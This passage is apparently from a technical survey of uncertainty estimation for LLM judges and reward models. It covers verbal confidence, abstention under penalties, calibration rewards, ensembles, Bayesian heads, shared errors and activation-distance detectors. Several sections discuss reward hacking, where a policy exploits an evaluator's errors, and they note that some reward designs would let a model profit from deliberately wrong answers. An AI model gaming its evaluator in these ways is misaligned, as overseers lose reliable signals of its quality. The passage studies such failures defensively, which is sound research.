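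Those models are now old, but in *Commit or Abstain?*, a legal pilot from October, Demir (2026) also found overconfidence. The model reads a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case. It then has to pick which of five statements describes what the earlier court decided, or answer "none". In about a third of the items, Demir had replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer.

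GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 such items and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. When no statement was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models of the same type as JEV. Its stated confidence was still somewhat informative, since treating answers below 90 as abstentions removed many of the wrong picks, though finding that threshold requires labelled data.

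The wording of the request can make a large difference to calibration. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, started with a prompt that already explained how to use the confidence scale. Hsiao then added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in past evaluations and an instruction to argue briefly for "true", then for "false", before deciding. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether texts were faithful to their sources, these additions cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.038. The judge also used more of the scale than before, which suggests that the warning did not simply lower all its confidence scores.

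Hsiao also compared stated confidence with G-Eval, a method that averages the possible ratings of a text, weighted by their token probabilities. The test used summaries that experts had rated for consistency, coherence and relevance. The experts agreed most on consistency and least on relevance. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as judges, the stated numbers did better than G-Eval on the more subjective qualities, contrary to the usual advice to prefer token probabilities. The comparison covers only four GPT models, and it measures how well the scores rank summaries, not how well calibrated the scores are.

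The same additions made models from before 2025 less accurate, so a prompt that works on one generation of judges needs to be retested on the next.

### Do models act on their own numbers?

A model that reports a confidence of 50% should decline to answer if a mistake would be very costly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models do this. They told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost λ points and abstaining scored 0, and they varied λ up to 100. With confidence c, answering has an expected score of c − λ(1 − c). It is worthwhile only if

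$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

At a penalty of 10, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.91, and at a penalty of 100 only if it is at least 0.99.

The models kept answering almost everything regardless of the penalty for errors, when they should have taken it into account in deciding whether to answer. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, but this was correct, because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an error is. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

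The table gives results for penalties of 10 and above on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The scores are divided by 1 + λ so that they can be compared across penalties. In the last column, a program applied the formula to the model's stated confidence and made the decision for the model.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score, model decides | Score, program decides |
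|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest case, because it answered despite reporting about 50% confidence on average. The 15% for GPT-4.1-mini looks worse than it is, because the measure counts every mismatch equally, however small, and this model's confidence was usually just below the threshold.

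Letting the program decide improved the scores of all ten models, but every score remained negative, while a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0. The scores stayed negative because the models' stated confidence was far too high on these questions, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85. Most of the models were much better calibrated on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the program's decisions improved all ten scores there too, but by less.

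These results come from question-answering tasks, so they are only indirect evidence of how a judge would behave. They are still a reason to have the judge report a number and leave the decision to the reasoning layer, instead of telling the judge to abstain when it is unsure.

### Does the number reflect anything internal?

When a model states a confidence of "90%", it may be repeating a figure that people often write, or the number may depend on something the model computes about its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides some evidence for the second possibility. It reports that models form a representation of confidence while they answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and that this representation contains information that the token probabilities lack.

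Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked whether the same representation helps a model notice its mistakes. They borrowed a distinction from neuroscience between first-order and second-order systems. In a first-order system, the signal that selects the answer also determines the confidence. A model that always picks its most probable answer would therefore always be most confident in that answer, and could never conclude that it was wrong. A second-order system evaluates the finished answer separately, much as people do when they can't recall a name but recognise that the one they just said is wrong.

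Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. The model confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so this check missed most of its errors.

Stated confidence and token probability were about equally good at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. Among the wrong answers, however, stated confidence predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 which ones the model would later reject, while token probability was no better than chance at 0.48. This fits the idea that stated confidence is a second-order signal, since it contains information about the model's evaluation of its answer that the token probabilities don't.

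The researchers found a stronger version of this signal in the activation at the line break right after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so this activation can depend on the question and answer but not on the later request to check the answer. A linear probe on the activation predicted, with an AUROC of 0.96, which wrong answers the model would reject. The best combination of the model's visible outputs reached 0.72. The stated confidence therefore conveys only part of what the model has computed.

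A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the team also intervened on the activations. They measured error detection with d′, which is 0 when a model confirms wrong answers as often as correct ones. On 1,000 questions, the experiments went as follows:

- **Corruption:** Replacing the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, which nearly abolished error detection.
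- **Restoration:** Putting the original activation back at the line break alone, in layer 30, recovered about 74% of the loss. Restoring the last answer token in layer 15 recovered about all of it. Two positions further on recovered nothing, although a probe could read the signal there too.
- **Removal:** In an otherwise intact run, averaging out the line break had almost no effect. In layer 27, averaging out the last answer token left d′ at 0.82, and averaging out both left it at 0.31.

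The activation at the line break is thus enough to restore most of the model's error detection but not necessary for it, apparently because the last answer token carries the same signal. Kumaran and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another developer.

The probe could also predict, to some extent, which errors a model would fix. Among the wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.61, while predictions from the model's visible outputs were no better than chance. For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.77 for the probe and 0.57 for the visible outputs.

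Most of these results concern a model checking its own short factual answers. Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had substituted, especially implausible ones, and checking substituted answers is closer to a judge's usual work. However, the signal mainly predicts what the model will conclude about an answer, so a judge that has learned to prefer long responses could have a clear internal signal in their favour.

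### Training with a calibration reward

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write a confidence q after its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

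$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while reporting 1 gives 0.40. Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

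Both terms are necessary, because with the penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The type of penalty also matters. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

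Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the remaining text often left the answer uncertain. The table compares the resulting model with an ordinarily trained one and with a separate classifier that predicts whether the ordinary model's answers are correct. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

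| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point. The increase in AUROC shows that the model did more than lower all its confidence scores. On the other datasets, ordinary training worsened calibration, while the calibration reward halved the error measured before training. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

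Part of the gain came from having the model analyse its uncertainty in writing before giving the number. This raised the average output to 249 tokens, from 92 under ordinary training. Without the analysis, the output averaged 113 tokens and the ECE was 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

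Stated confidence and agreement can also be combined. When the researchers sampled several answers and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was correct more often than with a simple majority vote. Averaging the stated confidence from several analyses of one fixed answer improved calibration only slightly, because the numbers were already similar.

Damani and colleagues used answer keys in their experiments. A developer training a judge the same way would need reference verdicts, and any bias in those verdicts would affect the judge's confidence.

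## Disagreement among evaluators that fit the same data

Training several evaluators on the same data and measuring how much their outputs differ gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which a single trained evaluator can't provide. If they all fit the data well, they should agree on inputs like those in the data but may disagree on others.

Three versions of the toy evaluator all have a weight of 1 on z₁ but have weights of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 on z₂. The two responses in a training pair typically differed by 2 along z₁ and by only 0.5 along z₂, so going from 0.8 to 1.4 changes a typical margin by only 0.3. The three versions therefore rank nearly all the training pairs alike. All three score A at 3.0, but they score B at 2.4, 3.3 and 4.2, so only the first scores A above B. They score C at 24, 33 and 42.

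*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that whether the spread counts as "epistemic" depends on what the developer deploys. If the developer will use one of the three versions, the spread is doubt about which one to use. If the developer deploys their average, there is no choice left to make, and the spread becomes part of the average's own uncertainty.

### Ensembles and dropout

In the cheapest kind of ensemble, all members share one frozen language model. It turns the prompt and response into an embedding z, and K small networks, called heads, each compute a score from z. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads with different random starting weights. The reward is the mean of their scores and the uncertainty is the standard deviation:

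$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - r)^2}$$

The starting weights matter because training does little to change how a head behaves on inputs that never occur in the data. *RewardUQ* includes an optional penalty that keeps each head close to its own starting weights, which preserves the differences between heads.

The heads can disagree only about information in the embedding. If the language model gives a strange response the same embedding as A, each of the 20 heads will give it the same score as A. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measured this kind of sharing in a model that predicts a robot's movements. Its five members were heads on one recurrent network, and each shared 89% of its parameters with the others. The spread of their predictions therefore can't reflect uncertainty that isn't already in the shared network.

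Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let each ensemble member compute its own embedding. An adapter leaves the language model's original weights in place and adds a small trained correction to the model's layers. *RewardUQ* trained eight adapters. Each member can then differ in its embedding, but the language model has to run once per member. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective than ensembles of linear heads against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors.

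Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, scores the same response several times with different units missing, and uses the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tested a version that has no separate reward head and instead bases the reward on how much more probable the response is under a language model trained on preferences than under the original model. This version applies dropout just before the last layer and uses 20 random patterns of missing units.

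The resulting spread depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. If we apply 10% dropout to the toy embedding and scale up the surviving entries to compensate, the standard deviations are 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 11 for C. The calculation uses only the sizes of the entries and their weights, so A and B are almost equal even though the data give a much less precise measurement of B's direction. Real embeddings have thousands of entries, and training with dropout also shapes the weights, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

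### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head calculates the disagreement without training any extra models. Its score is θᵀz, and before training the weights θ have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision λ (precision is one divided by the variance). After training, a Laplace approximation describes the weights that remain plausible as a Gaussian around the best-fitting ones, with covariance H⁻¹:

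$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

Each comparison adds information only along the direction in which its two responses differ. The factor wᵢ gives more weight to close comparisons. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in setting wᵢ to 1, so that a developer can add new comparisons without recomputing the whole sum.

For the toy evaluator, whose squared differences sum to 400 and 25, a prior precision of 1 makes H a diagonal matrix with entries 401 and 26. The uncertainties are

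$$u_A = \sqrt{\tfrac{3^2}{401}} = 0.15, \qquad u_B = \sqrt{\tfrac{3^2}{26}} = 0.59, \qquad u_C = \sqrt{\tfrac{30^2}{26}} = 5.9$$

| Candidate | Score | Uncertainty | Score ± two deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.15 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| B | 3.3 | 0.59 | 2.1 to 4.5 |
| C | 33 | 5.9 | 21 to 45 |

A and B are equally far from zero, but B's uncertainty is about four times A's. Their intervals overlap, so B's lead of 0.3 no longer looks meaningful, which the output probabilities couldn't show.

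However, C still looks clearly best. Multiplying an embedding by ten multiplies both a linear head's score and its uncertainty by ten, so the score is 5.6 times the uncertainty for both B and C. Restoring the factor wᵢ, which never exceeds 0.25, would roughly double the uncertainties or more, but B and C would still have the same ratio.

The head estimates the weight on z₂ as 1.1 ± 0.2. If quality is linear in z₂, C is excellent whether the weight is 0.9 or 1.3. The calculation accounts for uncertainty about the weights, but not about whether the relationship is linear. Training responses were typically only 0.35 from zero along z₂, so they provide no evidence that the relationship stays linear out to 30.

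The approximation can cover more of the network. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA, which applies it to the weights of LoRA adapters.

### Why scores need a common zero

The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so two heads can score every response differently and still predict the same preferences. Suppose one head gives responses A and B scores of 3.0 and 3.3, while another gives them 13.0 and 13.3. The standard deviation across the heads is 7.1 for each response, which suggests that the ensemble is highly uncertain, but both heads prefer B by 0.3.

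*RewardUQ* prevents this by also penalizing the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), averaged over the training pairs. This penalty pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. Developers often overlook this step, according to *RewardUQ*.

Centring on the training pairs may not be enough because, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) also note in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Ensemble members can therefore agree on the constants for training prompts but disagree on those for new prompts.

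The Bayesian head has the same problem. Suppose the toy embedding had a third entry that was always 1. It would cancel out of every comparison, so the data would provide no information about its weight, and the weight's precision would stay at the prior's value of 1. A's uncertainty would rise from 0.15 to 1.01, even though no preference had become less certain.

The solution is to measure the uncertainty of the difference between two responses by replacing z with z − z′ in the formula, which cancels the constants. For A and B, this gives a standard deviation of 0.61, about twice B's lead of 0.3.

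### The spectral-normalised Gaussian process

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by training an evaluator that reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs a single number for the preference. To this they add a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input, so that distances between embeddings remain informative about distances between inputs. A new last layer then turns the embedding h into D features and computes the preference g from them:

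$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma_k^2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh + b), \qquad g = \phi(h)^\top\beta$$

W and b are random and stay fixed, σₖ² sets the overall scale, and training adjusts β and the language model. The developer then freezes all the weights and goes through the training data once more to compute a covariance matrix Σ, where qᵢ is the predicted probability for pair i:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(h)}$$

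This is the Bayesian linear head with φ(h) in place of z. The important change is the cosine, which stays between −1 and 1 however long the embedding is. The score is therefore bounded, so a candidate like C can't win simply because its embedding is ten times as long as B's. The uncertainty u starts at 1 and also has a maximum. The evaluator divides g by u before computing a probability, which moves that probability towards 0.5 for unfamiliar pairs. The method needs only one pass through one model.

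Xu and colleagues trained such an evaluator from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. It was almost as accurate as an ordinary version on the benchmarks RewardBench (87.3% versus 87.7%) and RM-Bench (68.0% versus 68.7%). Its uncertainty u was higher on both benchmarks than on the HelpSteer2 pairs. Within each benchmark, it was wrong more often on pairs with higher u, so the team uses u to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge.

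But the evaluator was more accurate on RewardBench, the less familiar dataset, than on HelpSteer2's own validation pairs, where it reached 79.3%. Higher average uncertainty on a new dataset therefore doesn't mean that the evaluator will make more mistakes there.

### Heads that predict a variance

Some reward models have a second output that predicts the variance of the reward. This output estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is how noisy the preferences are for inputs like those in the data. Unlike an ensemble's spread, the predicted variance would not shrink towards zero with more labels. On an unfamiliar response, both the score and the predicted variance are extrapolations, and the variance will be low if the response's embedding happens to resemble those on which raters agreed.

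An ensemble of heads that each predict their own uncertainty provides estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* takes the aleatoric part from the heads' predicted uncertainties and the epistemic part from the differences between heads, and it calibrates the two separately.

### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compared ensembles of heads, LoRA ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head. It formed an interval r ± βu for each response and counted a verdict as confident if the two responses' intervals didn't overlap. By this test, the toy evaluator's preference for C over A would be confident, but its preference for B over A would not. The multiplier β was 2 for the heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so the methods' raw uncertainties are not on a common scale.

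Let T and F be the numbers of correct and wrong verdicts, and CT and CF the numbers of confident ones among them. The methods compete on the ranking score

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

Suppose an evaluator gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident on 40 of those and on 2 of the 20 errors. Its ranking score is 40/84 − 2/36 = 0.42. An equally accurate evaluator with zero-width intervals is confident on all 100 pairs, including the 20 errors, but still scores 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40. With 90% accuracy, this second evaluator would score 0.62. A high ranking score can therefore come mostly from accuracy, so it is a weak test of the uncertainty estimates.

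The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs. They also trained on preference data from Skywork (77,000 pairs) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and they tested everything on RewardBench. They started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which Skywork had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. LoRA ensembles and dropout required too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters.

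The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but it fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general Qwen3 model. With Qwen3, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which also train the language model. A frozen model's embedding may not separate good responses from bad ones, and a head can't recover information the embedding lacks. Most earlier studies had started from general models.

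Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew. *RewardUQ* attributes this to larger models being more overconfident, but its evidence is mixed. Confident errors became rarer with size, but more slowly than confident correct verdicts became more common. In the calibration plots, the models with 0.6 billion parameters gave more probabilities near 0.5 than those with 4 billion, but were slightly overconfident when they were certain.

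Calibration differed little between methods. The ECE was typically below 0.10, and the observed win rates rarely fell far outside the predicted bounds, though very wide bounds would also pass that check. The ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was an exception, with much worse bounds. *RewardUQ* did not test any method inside a reinforcement learning loop, where the inputs drift away from the training data, so the rankings may not hold there.

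### Errors that all the evaluators share

Disagreement can only reveal mistakes that differ between evaluators. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of judge j into a part c that all J judges share and an independent part dⱼ of its own. The variance of the average judge's error and the expected disagreement D (the mean squared distance of the scores from their average) are then

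$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(d)$$

The part of the error that all judges share doesn't affect their disagreement. With ten judges and a variance of 1 for both the shared and individual parts, the average of their scores has an error variance of 1.1 and the expected disagreement is 0.9. If the variance of the shared part rises to 4, the error variance rises to 4.1, while the disagreement stays at 0.9.

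No analysis of the scores alone can recover c, because adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding shared errors requires an outside reference or extra assumptions. A single stronger judge isn't enough as a reference, because its noise enters the measured error of every judge and looks like a mistake they share. Two references with independent errors, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge, can correct for this.

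The same analysis gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ,

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's error, and that using it to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with different random seeds to ensembles whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining helped more. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because all members shared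 some errors.

Models from different developers also make correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had language models estimate quantities they could only roughly guess. On its four datasets, the correlation between two different models' errors ranged from 0.37 to 0.60. At 0.60, any number of models combined would be worth at most 1.7 independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than across families, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

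*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar with multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Part of the majority vote's shortfall may come from giving weak models an equal vote. Neither test involved judging, but the wrong verdicts that three LLM judges shared with JEV suggest that evaluators also make the same errors as one another.

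### An audit of predicted risk

Checking an uncertainty estimate properly requires knowing the true uncertainty, which is rarely possible with human preferences. In a computer game, a researcher can find it by restarting from the same position thousands of times. Prasad (2026) did this in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, a July audit of distributional reinforcement learning, in which agents predict a distribution of future points for each action instead of just an average.

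Prasad looked for positions where the agent's predictions implied a risk trade-off between its two best actions, meaning that each was better than the other in some part of the predicted distribution. For example, one action might have a better worst case and the other a better best case. Prasad then played each action 2,000 times from the same position and compared the results with the prediction. The audit covered 33 agents, three training algorithms and three simple games.

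Among the 2% of positions with the largest predicted trade-offs, the replays refuted between 40% and 95% of the predictions at 95% confidence, depending on the game and algorithm. They confirmed none of the trade-offs in the 1,617 positions tested. In some Breakout positions, the ball was already lost and every replay ended with the same score, but the agent still predicted wide, different distributions for the two actions. Prasad also shuffled one algorithm's predictions among the positions, and the refutation rate rose only from 79% to 81%, so the agents were no better than chance at identifying where the risks were.

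The audit could detect real risk. In a test game where the agent chose between a fixed reward and a coin flip with the same average reward, the audit confirmed 97% of the predictions, and the predicted trade-offs correlated with the true ones at 0.92.

Agents trained on the same game with different random seeds predicted different trade-offs. At a position where one agent's prediction was among the largest, the other agents typically reproduced only 3.8% of its size. An ensemble should expose this kind of disagreement. Averaging its members' predictions removes errors that differ between them, but it can't add information missing from all of them. Averaging five members lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 57% in one game, from 95% to 81% in another and from 100% to 98% in the third, but the averaged predictions were still almost uncorrelated with the truth.

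Recalibration failed in the three real games for the same reason. In the test game, a correction fitted on some positions worked well on others. In the real games, the only correction that lowered the refutation rate shrank the largest predictions to 12–22% of their original size, and it revealed no real trade-off.

Acting on the predictions had mixed results. In Breakout, one algorithm's agents identified the safer action in 81% of 27 positions, compared with 44% for choosing the action with the higher average. In Seaquest, they identified it in 34% of 35 positions, compared with 63%. Prasad found no way to tell which result to expect.

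These agents predict the randomness of a game, so they are more like reward models that predict a variance than like ensembles. Unlike reward models, they also learn from their own changing predictions. We can therefore infer little about reward models from the percentages, but any evaluator's uncertainty can be checked in the same way, at the decisions that depend on it.

### Two sources of error in process rewards

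For process reward models, a change in the language model that continues the solution is another source of shared error. In October 2026, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided the error accordingly in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*. Let r be the predicted probability of success, q₁ the true probability for the language model that produced the training labels, and q₂ the true probability for the one now solving the problem:

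$$r - q_2 = \underbrace{(r - q_1)}_{\text{evaluator}} + \underbrace{(q_1 - q_2)}_{\text{policy}}$$

Suppose the evaluator predicts 0.85 for a step from which the original model would succeed 80% of the time and a weaker model 30% of the time. The evaluator's error for the original model is 0.05, and switching to the weaker model adds another 0.50. Qiao and colleagues call the two parts "PRM uncertainty" and "policy uncertainty", although the second is a systematic error whenever the new model is weaker.

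They tested the parts on mathematics problems with images. With the original language model, the errors centred on zero for familiar problems and were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters continued the solutions, the evaluator's scores were too high even on familiar problems.

Their method, BayesianPRM, uses an ensemble of heads on one language model. Each head includes a random network that training never changes, which keeps the heads from becoming identical. A further network, trained on separate data, predicts how reliable each head is for the given partial solution and sets its weight α. To counter overestimation, the method then shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores:

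$$\alpha_m' \propto \alpha_m\, e^{-r_m/\beta_2}$$

If two equally reliable heads give 0.9 and 0.5, a β₂ of 0.2 lowers the combined score from 0.70 to 0.55. If both give 0.9, the score stays at 0.9 for any β₂. All the heads learned from the same labels, so they can all overestimate a weaker model's chances by the same amount. Reweighting can't correct this because it never takes the combined score below the lowest head's score.

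BayesianPRM had an average ECE of 0.19 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.26 for a standard process reward model. Using it to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. Leaving out either the reliability weights or the shift towards lower scores reduced accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points per benchmark, which is similar to the variation between training runs. The tests used a language model with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method would work with a much weaker model, where the policy part of the error would be larger.

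## Distance from the training data in activation space

Output probabilities and ensembles react to an unfamiliar input only through its effect on the score. A developer can also compare new inputs with familiar ones directly. The procedure is to store the evaluator's activations for a reference set of inputs, summarise them, and measure how far a new input's activation lies from the summary. This distance is an OOD score, and computing it requires neither labels nor retraining. (Other OOD scores use the features of a sparse autoencoder or a model's prediction error.)

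### Computing the distance

The developer runs the trained evaluator on the reference inputs and keeps one embedding z for each. The summary consists of the mean embedding μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

If the entries are uncorrelated, as in the toy evaluator, this amounts to dividing each entry's deviation by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. With variances of 2 and 0.125,

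$$d_A^2 = \tfrac{3^2}{2} = 4.5, \qquad d_B^2 = \tfrac{3^2}{0.125} = 72, \qquad d_C^2 = \tfrac{30^2}{0.125} = 7200$$

B's squared distance is 16 times A's because the training responses varied much less in B's direction. The response with embedding (14, −10) has the same score as A but a squared distance of 898.

The distance d is closely related to the uncertainty u of the Bayesian linear head. In the toy evaluator, the matrix H is about 200 times Σ, so u is about d/14 and the two measures rank candidates almost identically. But with 10,000 comparisons instead of 100, u would fall to about a tenth of its value because the weights would be better known, while d would stay the same because B would still be an unusual response.

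For a classifier, developers usually compute a separate mean for each class and use the input's distance to the nearest one. A reward model has no classes, so they compute a single mean.

The k-nearest-neighbour distance skips the summary and compares the new embedding with the stored ones:

$$d_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference embedding. Computing this distance requires no assumption about the shape of the data. If the reference set contains short factual answers and long essays, an embedding halfway between the two groups may be close to the overall mean but far from every stored example, and only the neighbour distance would show this gap. Developers often scale all embeddings to length 1 first. In the toy evaluator, B and C differ only in length, so both become (0, 1).

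### Choices that change the result

**Layer and pooling.** Developers usually measure distance using the last activation before the output, because the score is computed from it. A language model has one activation per token, so the developer also has to reduce the response to one vector, for example by taking the last token's activation or the average. Averaging can hide a short anomaly. If 20 of 1,000 tokens shift by 10 units, the average moves by only 0.2.

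**Reference set.** Distance from the evaluator's training responses indicates whether an input is unfamiliar to the evaluator, while distance from the policy's responses before reinforcement learning indicates how far the policy has drifted. The two can differ because the evaluator may have been trained on other models' responses.

**Shrinkage.** A covariance matrix for embeddings with 1,024 entries contains about 525,000 distinct numbers. With 1,024 or fewer reference inputs, it has no inverse. With a few thousand, its smallest variances come out too small, which inflates distances in those directions. Shrinkage counters this by mixing in the average variance v:

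$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda v I$$

With λ = 0.5, the squared distances of A and B become 5.9 and 15. With λ = 1 they are equal, because only Euclidean distance remains. The λ that best describes the familiar data can be the wrong choice for detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance of an image classifier's features with the identity matrix, the fit to familiar images got worse, but the detection of unfamiliar ones steadily improved.

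**Threshold.** To get a false-alarm rate of 5%, the developer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances of familiar inputs. These inputs must be separate from the reference set, since every stored embedding is its own nearest neighbour. If the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the embedding has entries, so the developer can also calculate the threshold from that distribution. With two entries, the probability of exceeding d² is e^(−d²/2). This is 0.11 for A and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for B, so a threshold at 1% accepts A and flags B and C.

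### A reward model with an information bottleneck

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to detect reward hacking. Its reward model, InfoRM, learns an embedding that keeps as little information as possible beyond what predicts preferences.

InfoRM's encoder reads a prompt and response x and outputs a mean f^μ(x) and a spread f^σ(x) for each entry of the embedding. The embedding s is a random draw from that distribution, and a small network g turns it into a reward:

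$$s = f^\mu(x) + f^\sigma(x)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over preference pairs:

$$\log \sigma\big(g(s^+) - g(s^-)\big) - \beta \sum_{x \in \{x^+,\,x^-\}} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(S \mid x)\,\|\,\psi\,\big]$$

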